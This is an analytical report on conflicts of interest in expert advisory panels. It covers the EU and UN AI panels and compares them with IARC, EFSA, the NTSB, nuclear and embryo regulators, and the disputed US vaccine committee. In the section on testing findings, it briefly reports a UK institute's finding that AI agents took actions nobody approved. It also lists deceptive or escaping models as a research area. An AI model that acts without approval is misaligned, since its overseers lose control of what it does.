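| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | UN budget and voluntary contributions | Existing research |
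| METR | METR itself, though a developer decides whether to let it in | Mainly donors | Access and records from developers, and its own tests of released models |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Presumably each company | Presumably each company | Presumably company records |

The UN panel needs the least cooperation from developers, because the General Assembly asked it only to summarise existing research. It can therefore criticise a company without losing access, but it is the least likely to find a fault that nobody has published.

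### Different ties, different rules

Past employment, shareholdings, research funding, access to models and shared opinions can each affect advice differently, and the EU and UN rules cover some of them much better than others.

| Tie | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Current job with a developer | Barred | Allowed if disclosed |
| Past job with a developer | Declared if within five years | Disclosed if it may affect impartiality |
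| Shares in a developer | Current holdings above a set amount declared | Disclosed if they may affect impartiality |
| Research funding | Declared for the member and his or her institution, for five years | Disclosed if it may affect impartiality |
| Free access to models | Might count as "non-monetary support" for research | Not mentioned |
| Shared views about catastrophic risk | No bar | No bar |

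Shares are the easiest of these to deal with, because a member can sell them. Their influence is also predictable, since strict rules would usually lower their price and so give the member a reason to oppose them. A former employee's bias is harder to predict, because he or she may have sold every share and still trust old colleagues, or may have quit because he or she stopped trusting them.

Access matters more in AI than in most fields. A toxicologist can buy a chemical and test it without asking the manufacturer, but a researcher who wants to test an unreleased model has to ask its developer. Anyone can test a released model, though often without seeing its inner workings or turning off its safeguards. A researcher whose career depends on deeper access could lose it by offending a developer, even if the developer doesn't pay them.

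Shared views are the hardest to regulate because a member who thinks AI could kill everyone, or who thinks the idea is nonsense, takes that opinion into every discussion. Recusal would therefore mean leaving the panel. The EU and the UN both balanced their panels by nationality and gender, but neither set aside seats for different opinions about catastrophic risk.

### Captured by industry, or by people who fear AI?

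Some critics think AI companies have captured the experts. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that developers had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who said that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. Citing a 2024 drug case, they also argued that developers could legally challenge decisions that relied on the panel if it were not objectively impartial.

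*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* describes an earlier case of what worries them: Andrea Renda sat on the Commission's AI expert group while working at a Brussels think tank. Google, Facebook and Microsoft each paid the think tank €15,000 a year for membership, and belonged to an AI task force that he chaired. Neither Renda nor Luciano Floridi, another member of the expert group with links to industry funding, thought this was a conflict of interest. Under the new panel's rules, a member in Renda's position would have to declare the money but could probably still serve.

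Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argues instead that the panel can include researchers with ties to industry, as long as enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. The best AI researchers often have such ties, through grants, testing contracts or other dealings, and the article warns against a panel of "retirees, detached from cutting-edge AI model development". Shrishak and Ryan thought the Commission could easily find excellent academics without conflicts. The Commission filled 60 seats under a rule that excludes developers' employees, which supports them on that point. It is much less clear whether it could have filled the seats with people who had never worked for a developer or taken its money.

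Other critics worry about the influence of people who fear AI. DailyAI complained that the Homeland Security board had no representatives of open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download their models, and included "several effective altruists". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have made preventing AI catastrophe a priority. These critics think such people exaggerate remote dangers and steer governments towards restrictions.

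The EU panel's membership gives these critics some support. Its nominated chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the founding director of a Cambridge centre on risks that could end humanity. He and four other members are or were at another Cambridge institution, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge. Panel member Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), which organised a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of the same danger, is also a member and co-chairs the UN's panel. Because he is on both panels, any agreement between them is slightly weaker evidence than two separate opinions would be.

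Some of this concentration probably comes from the subjects the Commission chose before it picked any members. Its call for experts listed eight areas, including cyberattacks, testing for dangerous capabilities, and models that deceive people or escape control. People who study those subjects are more likely than other computer scientists to think them important. The call also included discrimination and fundamental rights, but mostly as parts of broader areas.

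An adviser who has worked in the AI industry and also warned of catastrophe can alarm both groups of critics. Before the US institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety in 2024, he had led research at OpenAI on keeping language models under human control and had said publicly that AI had a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe. Altman and Amodei, who sat on the Homeland Security board as industry leaders, had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

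A restrictive rule may also help some companies. If a panel called for expensive safety tests, or for limits on models that anyone can download, the largest developers might comply easily while open-source rivals struggled. Some critics of industry would count such a recommendation as capture, even though it is stricter than the status quo. To test fairly for capture, one would have to check both how strict a recommendation was and which companies it helped.

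### Testing both claims against findings

The UN panel's first report is evidence against the simplest version of industry capture. At least four members worked for AI developers, yet the report warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. The developers' employees either agreed with the warning or could not stop it. With only about four of the 40 votes, they would have needed many allies to block it.

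One would expect roughly the same report whether the safety-minded members were exaggerating or safeguards really were falling behind, so it does little to show whether those members exaggerated.

METR's findings are easier to check because they concern an attack that happened. OpenAI published its own report on the attack and had a strong reason to dispute an exaggerated account. If the danger METR described was real, its staff's fears about AI may have influenced which incident they investigated without distorting their findings.

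Britain's institute has also published results that developers would not have welcomed. In August 2026 it reported cases in which AI agents had taken actions that nobody had approved. An institute controlled by industry would have had a reason to withhold these findings. But the report does not prove that the staff were entirely unbiased, because it would also please people who fear AI and help the institute argue for a larger budget.

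One report that embarrasses a developer is weak evidence that an institute is independent, because even a timid institute would publish some. Suppose two institutes each obtain five embarrassing results. One has a 90% chance of publishing each result, and the other has a 30% chance because it is afraid of losing access. The first is almost certain to publish at least one of the five, but the second has an 83% chance of doing so.

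Knowing how many results there were would help much more. The bolder institute would publish all five about 59% of the time and the timid one about 0.2% of the time, a ratio of about 240 to 1. An institute could make this comparison possible by listing its planned tests in advance and later accounting for each one, even if it said only that it had withheld the details for security reasons.

Readers could not tell from such a list whether the institute had avoided the tests most likely to embarrass a developer, or had chosen only tests likely to produce alarming results. Critics on both sides could help by proposing their own tests, which the institute would run with the same access to the models.

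## How do other fields keep advisers apart from the people they judge?

Other fields must also judge hazards with the help of experts who have a stake in the answer. Some let these experts speak but not vote, or make them wait two years after working for a company. Others limit how many can sit on a panel, or put someone from outside the field in charge. Several of these rules mainly concern ties to companies, so they would do little about a virologist who depends on government grants. There is little evidence that any of these rules has changed what a panel concluded.

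### Experts who may speak but not decide

WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judges whether chemicals, foods, jobs and other exposures can cause cancer. For each volume of its *Monographs*, it assembles a working group of people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest (IARC, 2019). If the group needs the knowledge of someone with a conflict, that person can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists may join the discussions and help describe how people are exposed, but they may not chair, write about the cancer data or take part in the final classification.

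Members of an IARC working group may still be judging their own research, since most have published on the substance or on people's exposure to it. Someone who had no part in a study must therefore write or review its summary and lead the discussion of it, but the study's author can help decide the substance's classification. A toxicologist who has spent ten years showing that a chemical causes tumours would presumably like the group to agree. The rules are better at excluding people who would lose from a finding of danger than people who would gain from one. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, complains that IARC wrongly assumes scientists outside universities and research institutes have conflicts of interest, and that it admits them only as observers.

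The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives interested companies a larger role. It has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. To get enough expertise, it makes organisations such as aircraft makers and railroads "parties" to an investigation. Their technical staff, but not their lawyers, help the board's investigators collect the facts and check the factual report. The board then analyses the facts without them. A party can submit its own view of the cause, which goes on the public record, but only the board's five members vote.

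A party can undermine this arrangement by withholding facts. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in 1996, Boeing told the board it had no studies of whether fuel vapour could burn in the centre tank. It later emerged that Boeing had one on military 747s.

Similar trouble followed the derailment of a Norfolk Southern train in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Officials burned the vinyl chloride in five tank cars because they feared an explosion. *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern tried to interfere with derailment probe* (Funk, Krisher and Orsagos, 2024) reports that a railroad contractor told investigators it had kept no records of the cars' temperatures, but that an employee's text messages showed it had. The messages took about two months to reach the investigators. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said she had twice threatened the railroad with subpoenas, and called its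 abuse of the party system "unprecedented and reprehensible". Norfolk Southern said it had cooperated fully.

The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation and still draw on what that party knows. In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished information about a panel that had blown off a 737 in flight. NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would remain a party but could no longer see the information investigators were gathering or question other participants at the hearing. The board could still subpoena Boeing's records. The NSABB has no comparable power over a laboratory.

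Defenders of the party system told Salon (1999) that the findings are balanced when everyone has a conflict of interest. After a crash, the airline and the aircraft maker each have a reason to point out what the other has left out. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a RAND study commissioned by the board, concluded that the system worked well in most circumstances despite the conflicts. Gain-of-function laboratories have less reason to point out each other's omissions, because they would all lose from the same strict rule.

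Some experts wanted the board to rely more on government laboratories and universities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). That makes sense for aircraft, but most pathogen researchers work in those same institutions.

### Limits on who may join

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses things people might eat, including pesticides, additives and genetically modified crops. Since 2017 it has barred experts from its scientific panels for two years after they worked for, advised or took research money from a company in the field (Food Safety News, 2017). The EU's new AI panel has no such waiting period for former employees of AI developers.

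The policy put to EFSA's board in June 2024 keeps the two-year wait. It also bans anyone who currently works for, or owns shares in, a company affected by EFSA's advice, and treats campaign groups the same way. Practitioners can still present information to a panel as "hearing experts". In exceptional cases, an expert with a lesser conflict can get a waiver to join a working group that prepares material for a panel, but not to lead it or act as its rapporteur.

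An expert's laboratory can still receive up to 25% of its research budget in the relevant area from industry. Companies' contributions to publicly funded projects do not count towards the limit. A team with a budget of €1 million could therefore receive €250,000 directly from companies and another €100,000 through a public project, bringing industry's real share to 35%.

The two-year wait also covers only work on subjects that the expert's own group handles. Someone who advised a company about packaging last year could apparently judge its food additives this year. The European Parliament had asked for a broader rule four years in a row, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2017). EFSA's executives thought comprehensive rules would be "too impactful", presumably because such rules would exclude too many experts.

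*Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA*, by Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering, alleges that developers and supporters of engineered plants have gained considerable influence over EFSA's assessments of those plants. EFSA's policy would not necessarily exclude a developer who works at a public university, because it generally accepts research done in the public interest with public bodies.

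In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, used a broader definition of conflict for panels that write medical guidelines. Under this definition, doctors have a conflict if much of their income comes from the treatment in question, and researchers have one if they hold a related government grant. Anyone has a conflict if a recommendation would fundamentally help or harm their work or professional group. This comes close to counting every practitioner as conflicted.

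The Institute therefore could not ban everyone with a conflict. It recommended that panels exclude such people if possible, and otherwise keep them to a minority. The chair should have no conflict, and the panel's funders should have no part in writing the guideline. Specialists with conflicts could still advise the panel and review its drafts. The minority limit is fairly weak protection on its own, because seven members with a conflict on a panel of 15 need only one more vote for a majority.

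Many organisations adopt these rules and then break them. *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines* (Brems, Davis and Clayton, 2021) examined 46 organisations that had each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. It found public conflict-of-interest policies for 36, and looked at up to five guidelines from each organisation.

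| Rule | Organisations with the rule | Broke it in at least one guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Members with conflicts must be a minority | 16 | 12 |
| No chair or co-chair may have a conflict | 15 | 10 |

Some of these breaches may be technical, because Brems and colleagues counted every interest that members disclosed, while an organisation might count only those it thought relevant to the guideline. Still, it should not be hard to find one chair without a conflict in a field as large as cardiology or cancer medicine.

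### Changing who is in charge

Rules about individual members do not help much if the agency that runs the panel wants a particular result. Congress dealt with this problem by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety, much as NIH both funded and oversaw gain-of-function research. The commission had given the two jobs to different officials in 1961 and moved them to different sites in 1963, but critics still thought its safety rules were too weak. By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

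The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for nuclear safety and gave nuclear development to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Practitioners can contribute as NRC staff or through its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but the NRC has no reactor programme of its own to protect.

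The split did not immediately change how the regulators thought. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, much of whose staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. The split was also incomplete, since the Department of Energy still regulates safety at most of its own nuclear sites.

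Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the regulator that licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos, puts lay people in charge of its binding decisions. Under the 1990 act that created it, the chair and deputy chair must never have been doctors, worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or helped to decide whether to fund research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups. The minimum gives the lay majority some expertise to draw on, and the authority also sends research proposals to outside specialists.

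Lay control has not stopped controversial research. The authority licensed a team to clone human embryos in 2004, and in 2008 it let two teams put human DNA into animal eggs. In 2016 it allowed scientists at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of human embryos. Parliament had already decided that embryo research was acceptable and that no embryo could be kept for more than 14 days, so the authority did not have to settle the hardest moral question.

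A lay chair does not guarantee good supervision, however. In 2002 the public learned that a clinic in Leeds had fertilised a woman's eggs with the wrong man's sperm, and an official inquiry later criticised the authority's inspections. Clinics depend on technicians to label samples correctly, and inspectors need to know laboratory work to notice when technicians are likely to make mistakes.

### Why did IARC and EFSA disagree about glyphosate?

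Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup, originally a Monsanto product. In March 2015 an IARC working group classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people.

IARC and EFSA may have reached different conclusions because of who took part. IARC keeps people with industry ties out of its decisions, while EFSA relied on national regulators who routinely deal with companies. The two bodies also used different evidence and answered partly different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

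IARC assesses only whether something is a hazard, meaning that it can cause cancer. A risk is the probability that it will cause cancer at a given level of exposure. IARC puts processed meat in the same category as tobacco because it is equally sure that both cause cancer, although tobacco causes far more cases. A substance can therefore be a hazard without posing a significant risk to people who eat traces of it.

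EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard, so this distinction does not fully reconcile the two findings, although it is often used to do so. A better example of the distinction is a joint panel of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which in 2016 considered the risk from glyphosate in food and thought cancer unlikely. That finding is compatible with IARC's. Another difference between IARC's question and EFSA's is that IARC also considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA's conclusion covered glyphosate alone.

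The evidence differed more. IARC uses only public studies, so that anyone can check its reasoning. Companies seeking EU approval for a pesticide must submit their own safety studies, and EFSA could use these even when they were unpublished. A 2019 study by the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook suggests how much this can matter. He compared the tests IARC used to judge whether glyphosate damages DNA with those used by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had also found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. About 70% of the tests that IARC considered were positive, while nearly all of the manufacturers' unpublished tests that the EPA used were negative. Benbrook had been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, but his explanation, that the two bodies relied on different evidence, does not require either to have been biased.

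IARC's rule also kept out unpublished results from a large study of American farmers and other pesticide users. Reuters reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired the working group and had helped run the study, knew that these results showed no link between glyphosate and cancer. He testified that they would have made IARC's classification less likely. The rule therefore prevented Blair from using evidence of safety from his own study, which counts against the view that IARC's members were simply looking for danger.

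Membership could have mattered most where IARC and EFSA judged the same evidence, which included some experiments on mice and rats. IARC gave weight to signs that tumours became more common as the dose rose. EFSA put more emphasis on comparing each dosed group with the undosed animals, and on how often such tumours had appeared in untreated animals in the past. Academic scientists and regulators may have learned different conventions for reading such studies, so the disagreement could reflect professional bias even if no one had a financial motive.

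Company influence is easier to find in EFSA's documents than among the reviewers who judged them. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment wrote the first draft of the European assessment. In 2019 an analysis commissioned by members of the European Parliament found that the draft copied long passages from the manufacturers' application. The institute said reusing an applicant's text was normal practice. A ban on industry employees does not address this, because a reviewer with no stake in the outcome may still start from the industry's description of the evidence.

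Christopher Portier, an American statistician, attended IARC's meeting on glyphosate as an invited specialist rather than a working group member because he worked part-time for an environmental group. He could speak in the discussions but had no part in the classification. Soon afterwards he became a paid consultant to lawyers suing over glyphosate. In its 2019 rules, IARC asks working group members not to take consulting work on a substance until the full volume is published, but it does not ask the same of invited specialists.

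Each side has accused the other of having interests at stake. In *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, Infante accused companies of campaigning to discredit IARC and cut its funding, and argued that experts without conflicts of interest should settle the science. Relying on such experts would not have ended the glyphosate dispute, since neither body had current industry employees judging the evidence.

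The 2015 findings differed in membership, evidence and question all at once, so comparing them alone can't separate the effects of the three. That would require changing one at a time. For example, a group chosen under IARC's rules could have judged EFSA's full set of studies. If it had still called glyphosate a probable cause of cancer, that would have been good evidence that membership or training mattered. The difference in evidence probably explains a good part of the disagreement, but the effect of membership is unknown.

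### Would these rules apply to a virologist?

Suppose a virologist at a public university does gain-of-function research with NIH money and has no company ties. The table shows roughly how each design would treat her if a government used it to judge that research.

| Design | Who decides | What practitioners can do | Could this virologist help to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | Experts without conflicts | Join discussions and describe exposure | Probably, since public grants and published research do not normally exclude a member |
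| EFSA | Experts without recent company ties in the subject | Present information, or join a working group with a waiver | Yes |
| Institute of Medicine | A panel on which members with conflicts are a minority | Advise, review drafts and fill a minority of seats | Yes, but not as chair |
| NTSB | Five board members | Supply facts and propose findings | No, if her laboratory was a party |
| The 1974 nuclear split | A separate regulator | Work for it or advise it | Perhaps, but NIH could not run the review |
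| The embryo authority | A board with a lay chair and no practitioner majority | Fill between a third and half of the other seats | Yes, but not as chair or deputy |

IARC and EFSA have the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest, but those rules would probably restrict a pathogen researcher the least, because they were designed for hazards that companies produce. The Institute of Medicine's definition of a conflict of interest fits pathogen research better because it includes government grants and professional interests.

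Moving oversight to a separate agency, as was done with nuclear power, would address NIH's conflict of interest but not the panelists'. The new agency could still fill its panel with virologists, who might worry about offending NIH if it continued to fund them. But the designs can be combined. An agency outside NIH could have a lay chair, limit the number of practitioners who vote, and hear from the rest as invited specialists.

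### When there are too few outsiders

The Institute of Medicine accepted that some experts with conflicts "may simply be without substitutes", which is most likely in a small field.

Suppose 60 people understand a type of experiment well enough to judge it, 80% of them have a conflict of interest, and half of the others are willing to serve. That leaves six people without conflicts. If members with conflicts must be a minority, the panel can have at most five of them, for a total of 11. In a field of 20 people, the same percentages leave two people without conflicts, so the panel can have at most three members. A cap on members with conflicts that works reasonably well in a medium-sized field could therefore make it impossible to form a useful panel in a small one.

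One solution is to recruit people who know how to judge evidence but do not do the experiments. The American College of Chest Physicians did this for its guidelines on preventing blood clots. Specialists in research methods who had no conflicts of interest led the writing and had the final say on the quality of the evidence, while clinicians with conflicts supplied subject knowledge. A pathogen panel could use statisticians, biosafety engineers and people who analyse industrial accidents. They would still need a virologist to tell them whether a mutation was likely to make a virus spread, but they could ask her how she knew and how often such predictions had been wrong.

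Letting practitioners advise but not vote also loses less knowledge than excluding them altogether. Under rules like IARC's, the six members of the National Academies' engineered crops committee who had industry interests could have explained the technology to the other 14 and left them to judge it. The 14 would also have needed to hear from plant scientists who disagreed with the six.

### Has any design changed a finding?

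Hardly any of the evidence compares panels' decisions with and without these rules. The Institute of Medicine noted that an earlier committee had found no systematic studies of whether a guideline's content was associated with who funded it. The Institute also cited a survey in which 7% of guideline writers thought their own ties to industry had affected their recommendations, while nearly 20% thought their co-authors' recommendations were open to industry influence. People may underestimate their own bias or exaggerate other people's, so neither figure shows how many recommendations would have changed.

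According to Brems and colleagues, studies have found that guideline authors endorse a drug more often when they have a related financial tie. But capping the number of authors with such ties may not change the recommendation, since the rest of the panel might have reached the same result, as on the FDA drug committees that Lurie and colleagues studied.

With little extra effort, IARC could get better evidence on whether excluding invited specialists from classifying substances makes a difference. The specialists hear the same discussion as the working group, so each could confidentially write down how they would have classified the substance. After several volumes, the agency could compare their answers with the working group's, though this would not show who was right.

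The East Palestine investigation shows that a company can help gather the facts without controlling the conclusion. Norfolk Southern defended the decision to burn the vinyl chloride, but the board found the decision flawed and blamed the railroad and its contractors for withholding information that the chemical's manufacturer had provided. Whether a board that included railroad employees would have voted differently can't be known, but it would probably have criticized the railroad less harshly.

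The nuclear split provides only a poor before-and-after comparison. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, led to stricter fire rules. The Atomic Energy Commission might also have tightened its rules after such a fire, though it was supposed to promote the industry it regulated.

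## What happens when conflict-of-interest rules are used to remove experts?

Officials can use conflict-of-interest rules to remove advisers they disagree with, because they often decide which ties count as conflicts. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its grants from its advisory committees, but not scientists who worked for the companies it regulates. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited conflicts of interest when he dismissed all 17 members of the government's main vaccine panel. There is little sign that either change made the advice more neutral. Judges ruled against both, largely because officials had departed from established practice without explaining why. The government has appealed part of the vaccine ruling.

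### The EPA's ban on grant holders

On 31 October 2017 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, issued a directive barring anyone who received an EPA grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. Scientists had to choose between the grant and the seat. The directive exempted people from state, tribal and local governments that received EPA money. It did not similarly bar industry employees, who stayed eligible under the ordinary ethics rules.

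Pruitt argued that advisers should be independent of the agency they advise. He said members of three committees had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years. Roberts and Relman had raised a similar concern about NIH's role in reviewing gain-of-function research.

Congress's audit office later found that academics' share of the EPA's Science Advisory Board had fallen by more than 20 percentage points. People from industry and state governments filled more of the seats. Pruitt had also declined to renew some members' terms, so the directive was not the only cause.

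A ban on panel members who hold agency grants changes a panel's balance even if the agency never appoints another industry scientist. Suppose a board has five industry scientists and 15 academics, eight of whom hold agency grants. If the eight leave and nobody replaces them, industry's share rises from 25% to 42%.

Three federal courts ruled on the directive in 2020. In February a judge in New York found that the EPA had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier view that a grant did not in itself create a conflict, and in April she struck down the ban. That month an appeals court in Washington also faulted the EPA's explanation. The appeals court in Boston had ruled in March that judges could enforce the fair-balance requirement, which allowed a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists to proceed. None of the courts ruled out treating an agency's own grants as a conflict of interest.

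The EPA did not appeal the New York ruling, but the membership of its committees remained unstable. In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the air quality committee, and in January 2025 the second Trump administration did the same.

### Conflicts on the vaccine panel

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. It has more influence than most advisory bodies, because federal laws tie insurance coverage and government vaccine purchases to its recommendations once the CDC's director adopts them.

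Kennedy called the members he dismissed a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026), in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*. He had earlier said that 97% of the panel's members had conflicts. That figure came from a 2000 congressional report on a single vaccine, according to Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*. Kanter and Lurie had each studied how conflicts affect votes on the FDA's drug committees. With Mankowitz, they counted the conflicts that ACIP members reported at 99 voting meetings.

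| Average share of voting members at a meeting | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Shares, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

In the most recent period, meetings had about 14 voting members on average, and fewer than one per meeting reported a conflict. Even in the worst year, the average share reporting one was 43%. The figures are self-reported, but they may overstate the problem because some members listed past relationships or ties that the CDC did not consider conflicts.

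Only one of the 17 dismissed members had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*. She had run vaccine trials and recused herself from decisions on vaccines related to her research.

These numbers are strong evidence against Kennedy's claim about industry money, but not against a different complaint from Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has represented him. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri says the old members cared almost exclusively about promoting vaccines and paid little attention to safety, which is an accusation of professional bias. But most experts on immunisation probably favour vaccines because of the evidence, so the old members' support for vaccines does not show that they were biased.

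### The new members and their votes

Kennedy announced his first replacements two days after the dismissals and added others over the next eight months. By March 2026 the panel had 15 members. Federal judge Brian Murphy reviewed their backgrounds in an order that government lawyers Woodward and Zorn attached to their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026).

Murphy could find no vaccine expertise for six members: a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a paediatric cardiologist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon. He thought three others had some relevant experience but not enough. They were Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management who had written two papers on Covid vaccines; Robert Malone, who had worked on early mRNA technology more than 30 years earlier; and an epidemiologist who specialised in tuberculosis. That left six with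 meaningful experience, including two recent appointees whose qualifications Murphy assumed without checking.

The government's vaccine recommendations changed considerably, but the new panel was responsible for only some of the changes.

| Date | Change | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No Covid vaccine recommendation in pregnancy; healthy children to decide with a doctor | Kennedy and the CDC, before the dismissals |
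| June 2025 | No flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | New panel |
| September 2025 | Covid vaccination no longer routine for adults or children | New panel |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, no longer routine for babies whose mothers test negative | New panel, by 8 to 3 |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccines cut from 17 to 11 | CDC's acting director, without the panel |

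The CDC adopted all three of the panel's decisions. But the administration bypassed the panel when it made the largest change, in January, even though Kennedy had already chosen the panel's members. Officials instead consulted the heads of three other health agencies and compared the American schedule with those of other countries.

### The March 2026 ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and later added a challenge to the new panel. On 16 March 2026 Murphy temporarily blocked 13 of the 15 appointments, the panel's three disputed votes and the January changes to the childhood schedule. He did not reinstate the 17 former members.

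ACIP's charter requires its members to know about immunisation, vaccine research or vaccine safety, and Murphy found that most of the new members did not appear to have this knowledge. He wrote that a "committee of non-experts" could not represent a fair balance of views within the relevant scientific community. He did not rule on whether the members shared Kennedy's opinions or whether Kennedy had influenced them improperly.

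Murphy also took the hurried selection as a sign that Kennedy had paid little attention to the law. Choosing new members had traditionally taken about two years. The CDC invited candidates widely and asked them for references and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed the candidates. Kennedy had been in office for less than four months when he named his first appointees, and the department had published no call for nominations. It gave the court no explanation for departing from its own procedures.

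Murphy's ruling therefore rested partly on two documents that an agency can change, ACIP's charter and its membership balance plan. GSA had stopped requiring membership balance plans in December 2025, and a judge reviewing a panel without one would have less to compare its membership with. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports critics' fears about a revision of the charter.

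Murphy acknowledged that the members might have more vaccine experience than he had seen evidence of. The government had given him only the short biographies on ACIP's website. Siri, who supports the new panel, complains that government lawyers could easily have supplied full CVs but did not.

### The appeal

The government appealed in April, but only against the block on the 13 appointments. The panel's votes and the January schedule will therefore stay blocked even if the appeal succeeds.

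Woodward and Zorn argue that courts can review only an agency's final actions, and that appointing an adviser is not one. The panel's advice has no effect until the CDC's director adopts it, so in their view the medical groups should challenge the director's decisions instead. They also say that Murphy went too far by blocking four members he had not found unqualified, when he could have blocked only as many as necessary to restore balance. Levi, one of the 13, said in The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* that he did not see how a judge was qualified to assess the members' expertise. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that has tried to join the lawsuit.

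At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges seemed sympathetic to the argument about the remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Andrew Pincus, for the medical groups, replied that the block protected public health. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

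The United States has no working vaccine panel. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a blog post sympathetic to the administration's vaccine plans, reports that ACIP has cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for February 2027, and that the CDC asked for nominations on 30 October. The delay could, for example, affect insurance coverage of a new flu vaccine from Moderna. The FDA approved it in August, but if ACIP does not recommend it by the end of the year, insurers need not cover it until at least January 2029, according to a Guardian report summarised in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*.

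Each side blames the other for the delay. Experts told the Guardian that Kennedy could have appointed a lawful panel at any time. Zorn told the court that any new panel would end up "right back in court". The medical groups' lawyer had promised to challenge any panel that was unqualified or improperly chosen, but a qualified panel chosen through the usual process would presumably survive a challenge.

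### Grants and company money

A research grant and a company salary can both influence an adviser, but not necessarily in the same direction. The table shows how strict advice would probably affect four kinds of adviser and how the EPA's rule would have treated them.

| Adviser | Effect of strict advice on the adviser's income or funding | Treatment under the EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Academic with an EPA grant to study air pollution | Little, or perhaps more studies to do | Barred |
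| Employee of a company that emits the pollution | Could reduce it | Eligible |
| State official whose agency has an EPA grant | Little | Eligible |
| Virologist with an NIH grant for gain-of-function research | Could end it | Barred, if NIH had the same rule |

An academic with an EPA grant is mainly tempted to please the agency, which would mean favouring strict rules under one administration and loose rules under the next. A company employee has a more consistent reason to want loose rules. A virologist funded by NIH has both problems, because strict advice would stop the experiments that NIH pays for. A ban on grant holders therefore makes more sense for a panel on gain-of-function research than it did for the EPA's committees, although it would exclude many of the people who best understand the experiments.

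### Who decides what counts as a conflict?

At the EPA and on the vaccine panel, the official who appointed the advisers also decided which interests disqualified them. Kennedy objected to ties with medical organisations as well as to company money. He removed representatives of medical organisations from the working groups that prepare ACIP's recommendations, on the grounds that the organisations were "special interest groups".

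The medical groups do have interests at stake. To show that the January changes harmed them, they gave Murphy evidence that doctors would have to spend unpaid time discussing vaccines that had been routine. The Institute of Medicine defines a conflict broadly enough to include effects on a member's profession, so this burden might count as one. But a panel that excluded everyone who gives vaccines would know much less about how its advice works in a clinic.

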